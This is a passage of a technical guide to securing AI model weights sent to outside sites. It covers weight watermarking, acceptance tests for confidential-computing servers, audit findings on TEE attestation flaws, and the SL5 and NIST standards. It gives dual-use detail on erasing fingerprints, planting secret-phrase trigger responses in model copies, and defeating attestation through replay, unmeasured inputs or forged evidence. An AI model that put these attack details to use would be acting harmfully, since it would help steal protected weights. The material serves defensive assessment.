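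AACS had a similar problem with title keys, which identify the film but not the player they were leaked from. According to slides published by the Chaos Computer Club, it used watermarks and "sequence keys" for tracing. In this scheme, different players decrypt slightly different versions of a film, so a pirated copy contains clues about which player made it.

The equivalent for a model is to mark the weights. Suppose the developer secretly picks 1,000 weights and moves each one slightly up or down, following a different random pattern for each customer. If a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the 20 patterns. The culprit's pattern should match at all 1,000 places, and an innocent customer's at about 500, by chance. Even if the thief scrambles 80 per cent of the marks, the culprit's pattern still matches at about 600. The chance that a given innocent customer's pattern would match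 at that many places is less than one in a billion.

Two customers who compare their copies can find and erase the roughly 500 marks that differ. The other 500 still match both customers, but match anyone else only about half the time. If ten customers cooperated, only about two marks would survive. So many people are unlikely to cooperate, so the bigger danger is a single thief who alters every weight a little. Compressing the model to 4 bits rounds the weights, which may remove small marks even if nobody is trying to. Larger marks survive better but may make the model worse.

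Comparing weights also requires a copy of them. If the thief keeps the files and sells only access to the model, the developer has to look for marks in its answers. It could train each customer's copy to respond in a particular way to a different secret phrase, then try all 20 phrases on the suspicious service. Further training might remove the response, and the thief can filter out answers that look odd. If the thief uses the model only in private, the developer can't run this test.

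Naor and colleagues instead describe how to trace a stolen device key. The investigator feeds an illegal decoder test messages that only some devices' keys can open, and uses the results to narrow down the group containing the stolen key. Repeatedly halving a group of 1,280 suspect devices takes about 11 steps to identify one. This worked in principle for films because pirates had to keep supplying a decoder for new discs. But someone who has stolen one build of a model can pass on the plaintext weights, which can be used without a decoder.

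## Testing a deployment against a named attacker

Before the developer sends real weights to a site, an assessor has to accept or reject the deployment. The assessor should test it with a dummy model and a worthless key. The first test should check that an approved server works. NVIDIA's list of acceptance tests begins the same way, with an approved CVM that receives a non-sensitive test key. A server that refused every request would pass most of the later tests, so after each one the assessor should restore the approved configuration and check that the server starts again.

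The assessor also has to read the reason for each refusal. If they change the guest image and the log shows a network error, they have learned nothing about whether the measurement check works.

### Eight tests in order

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered weight file | The server won't load the build | The server answers prompts, perhaps after logging a warning |
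| 2. Older signed build | The broker withholds the old key, and the server rejects the version number | Version 7 runs after somebody restores a backup |
| 3. Changed guest image | The broker refuses, and the log names the changed measurement | The server gets the key, or the measurement stays the same |
| 4. GPU outside protected mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails | The server starts with one unprotected GPU |
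| 5. Expired or revoked certificate | Attestation fails before key release | The verifier treats old or missing data as "good" |
| 6. Replayed evidence | The broker refuses | The log shows two releases for one nonce |
| 7. Broker outage | A restarted server can't load the model, and a running one stops when its lease ends | A restarted server finds a copy of the key somewhere |
| 8. Emergency stop of key release | No server gets the key again, and running ones stop within 24 hours | A server restarts successfully after the stop |

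NVIDIA's list covers tests 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Its check that a retired key is unavailable covers part of test 2. The list has no direct equivalent of tests 1 and 6, so the assessor has to add them.

In the altered-file test, flipping one bit of the ciphertext tests only the GCM tag. The assessor should also encrypt an altered file under the test key. Its tags will then be valid, so only the signature check can catch it. The assessor should then delete the signature file and try again.

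The broker should withhold the key for an older build, and the server should reject the build even if it gets the key. The assessor needs to test these two barriers separately. To test the server alone, the developer can have the broker release version 7's test key. The assessor then restores the server's disk from an earlier snapshot and repeats the test. A server that keeps its highest version number in an ordinary file will now accept version 7, because restoring the disk also restores the older number.

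NVIDIA's test of the guest image includes changes to the firmware, the disk image and the number of virtual processors. For Kubernetes, NVIDIA adds changes to the container image and the GPU assignment. The harder cases are inputs that the measurement leaves out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two that the security company found before Meta launched the feature. The system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used one to load malicious code while attestation still passed. The measurement also left out the tables that a virtual machine uses to identify its hardware. A malicious host could have used them to add a fake device with access to protected memory.

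Meta fixed both problems, but other systems probably have similar ones. The assessor should ask for a list of everything the CVM reads from the host, change each item one at a time, and check that the server rejects the change or handles it safely.

For test 4, the assessor should switch the eight GPUs out of protected mode one at a time, because the software might check only the first. They should also send CPU evidence to the broker without any GPU evidence. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a high-severity finding that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPUs' attestation.

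NVIDIA is unlikely to revoke a working GPU for a test, so the assessor can give a test verifier a revocation list that names one of the site's GPUs, then delete the list, and then move the clock past a certificate's expiry date. Each change should cause a refusal. A test verifier with its own root certificate also lets the assessor create evidence in which the firmware reports a newer version than the chip's certificate shows. WhatsApp's software originally accepted the version the firmware reported, so an attacker with old, compromised firmware could have reported a newer version.

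Replay needs three attempts:

1. Send the same successful request twice.
2. Answer a new nonce with old evidence.
3. Relay fresh evidence from an honest server, but substitute a laptop's public key.

The second attempt would have succeeded against the early WhatsApp system, because its evidence contained no random value from the person connecting. An attacker who had broken into one CVM and copied its keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely.

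During the broker outage, the assessor restarts one server and leaves another running for more than 24 hours. They should also watch how the site's staff respond. If the staff get the model working again by switching off a check, the deployment fails the test even though the software behaved correctly.

To test the emergency stop, the assessor asks the operator to block the site's network as soon as the developer gives the order, and measures the time until the last server stops answering. Any backup broker must also stop releasing the key. The dummy model can contain a recognisable pattern, which the assessor can search for in GPU memory after the lease ends, using a test machine with debugging switched on. If the pattern is still there, the server has stopped answering without erasing the weights.

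A passing result applies only to the configuration tested. NVIDIA provides a template for recording that configuration, including the server model, processor firmware, GPU firmware and image hash, with a named owner for each entry. The assessor should compare this record with every server at the site and repeat the tests on any that differ.

### What passing does not show

The public test suite for the Weight Custody Manifest has 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. According to Help Net Security, it uses synthetic root certificates and skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. An ordinary laptop could presumably pass all 91 checks. A pass shows that the code applies the protocol's rules correctly, but it is not evidence about the 1,280 servers in the example, which have to be tested directly.

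Even those tests can't detect an operator who has already extracted a CPU's attestation key but left the server unmodified.

The assessor can at least send a request from a genuine server that isn't on the site's register, to check that keys from outside the fleet are useless. WhatsApp's system would originally have failed this test. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Meta had not tied attestation to its own machines, so an attacker could have impersonated the system with any compromised AMD processor of the right type.

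Attestation can also be genuine but cover less than users assume. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes an audit of Venice, a commercial AI service with optional prompt encryption. The user's computer encrypts the prompt for a key, and an Intel attestation proves where that key came from. But the CVM that holds the key is a gateway run by Phala. The gateway decrypts the prompt and passes it through a router to the GPU server. The user can check the gateway directly but relies on it to check the next machine.

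Bednar, who writes software for connecting to Venice, confirmed the first two machines in this chain and found several gaps:

- The gateway used a development version of dstack and built its program at start-up, so the attestation didn't identify the exact code.
- Somebody might have added a key for remote login as administrator, and the attestation couldn't show whether they had.
- The system recorded the result of checking the next machine, but didn't always stop if the check failed.
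- The attestation didn't cover the software running the model or the weights themselves.

Bednar still considers this better evidence than a promise not to keep logs. But if the same gap existed on a server holding secret weights, the possible administrator login would be enough reason for the developer to reject the deployment. An assessor should ask for a diagram of every machine that handles the weights or K, with the measured software marked on each.

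According to Trail of Bits, tests that deliberately supply bad inputs would have revealed many of WhatsApp's problems. Its 12-week review found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The eight tests above are quicker, but they shouldn't replace a review of the source code.

### The SL5 draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would need to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1, covers only requirements that take a long time to prepare for, so a deployment could meet all of them and still fall short of SL5.

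Current GPUs meet some of its requirements for accelerators:

| Feature | Requirement in the draft | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A key built in at manufacture that the host can't read | Blackwell has a fused signing key |
| Memory | The accelerator blocks the host, which can't override it | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Links between accelerators | Hardware encryption | Blackwell encrypts them; Hopper doesn't |
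| Code | The accelerator checks signatures on all the code it runs | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE to verify code |
| Tampering | Protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the compute cores | NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks |

Blackwell's dependence on the CPU is the most important gap, because TEE.fail showed that an operator can forge the CPU's evidence. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the CPU. No NVIDIA server on sale today offers this protection.

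Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against composition attacks, in which a host combines approved operations to do something nobody approved. For example, if one operation copies a block of memory and another sends results to the host, running them in the wrong order could send out weights. The accelerator could accept only approved sequences, or the developer could combine the operations into larger programs and check that none of them leaks data. They say that current products lack such protection.

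To test the hardware, they have the buyer try a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The buyer checks that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Testing 59 randomly chosen GPUs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one in twenty:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

But if an attacker tampered with just one of the example's 10,240 GPUs, the same sample would include it 0.6 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a targeted attack, though it can find a bad production batch.

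The rules for buildings come largely from US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Servers with access to the weights go in windowless, radio-shielded rooms with interlocking double doors, and two specially vetted people must be present. Anyone else, including a repair technician, needs an escort. The racks must cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

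The draft requires keys to be stored in hardware that the host can't reach. It also requires two people to approve sensitive key operations, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group. The example's threshold control, which requires three of five custodians to approve, would satisfy the approval requirement if the custodians had the right vetting.

None of the example's connected sites could meet all of the draft's requirements, because it bans connections between the protected network and any outside network. Under that ban, a bank's staff couldn't send prompts from their ordinary computers. The draft is mainly meant to protect a developer's internal research. An assessor should also be sceptical of a supplier that claims to comply, because the draft lets an organisation's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that provides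 meaningful assurance.

### NIST's prototype

The US government's closest counterpart is much less strict. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report (IR 8320E), describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model in an Intel confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud, and presents it as one possible solution. The prototype has no GPU, and the draft gives an assessor little help with accelerators or the security of a customer's building.

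Its most useful idea is to require two independent policy checks before a key is released. The broker checks the attestation against its own policy, then requests the key from a separate key management system, which applies a second policy. An intruder who changes the broker's policy would still have to get past the other one. In the sample settings, however, the broker looks for the key management system on its own machine, so an administrator of that machine might control both systems.

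Bartock and colleagues also took shortcuts to make the demonstration easy to set up. The model's server stores the broker administrator's password in a plain text file and doesn't verify the broker's certificate. They warn against storing secrets this way, but engineers often start from sample files, so an assessor should look for both shortcuts. In a real deployment, the stored password could let an intruder in the serving software take over the broker, and the missing certificate check would let an attacker set up a fake one.

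### A criminal with network access

Suppose a ransomware gang breaks into the network at site 7 and the developer's office. The gang has two realistic routes to the weights. It can steal a broker administrator's login, or exploit a bug in the software that runs the model.

The most important control is that the HSM itself checks the release policy and accepts changes to it only with three custodians' signatures. The assessor should log in as a broker administrator, try to approve a new measurement, and confirm that the HSM rejects it. They should also ask for a record of every policy change since installation, with the signatures.

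For the second route, the assessor needs a report from an outside team that had the serving software's source code and tried to break in through prompts. The assessor should then have the servers try to send 100 GB of random data out of the site. At the site-wide cap of 3.2 MB per second, this takes almost nine hours, and somebody should notice and stop it well before then.

If the deployment passes these checks and the eight tests, the developer can reasonably accept its defenses against this attacker. An undiscovered bug in the serving software is the main remaining risk.

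### A dishonest site administrator

An administrator who attacks only through software has to get past the CPU's TEE, the most important control here. NVIDIA's acceptance tests include attempts to log in remotely, open a console, attach a debugger from the host and dump the virtual machine's memory. The assessor should have the site's administrator try all of them and should keep a record of each refusal. The assessor also needs a list of every CPU model and firmware version, which should contain no AMD EPYC Milan processors.

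The TEE is much weaker against an administrator who opens the server, so the deployment depends on a locked cage and guards who don't work for the customer. The SL5 draft sets a maximum alarm response time of five minutes where secret material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. A running server has K or the weights in memory, and 15 minutes could be long enough for an attack like TEE.fail to succeed, so the assessor should insist on five.

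The best evidence is an unannounced test in which the assessor opens the cage at night and times how long the guards take to arrive. The assessor should also compare the record of every cage opening with the repair records and investigate any opening without a matching repair.

The example puts the servers in customers' own buildings without such a cage. If theft of the model would be serious, the developer should reject each site until it has added the cage and passed the alarm test. A bank might well agree, since it already guards its vaults and data centres.

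### A state that controls the building

A government can order the guards to leave, keep a server for months and take it apart in a laboratory. The SL5 draft's building rules don't solve this problem, because they depend on the site being controlled by the organisation that protects the weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes TEE-level security as insufficient for highly sensitive national security environments and proposes stronger hardware protection for weights.

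The developer's choice of where to send the model is the only control that matters much. The assessor should ask who owns the building, who employs the guards, and which laws could force the owner or the employer to give access. The assessor should also demand a report from an independent laboratory that spent months trying to extract keys from the same CPU and GPU models that the deployment uses. The report would almost certainly confirm the published attacks on the CPUs.

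The developer should therefore reject such a site unless it would be willing to give that government the unencrypted weights.
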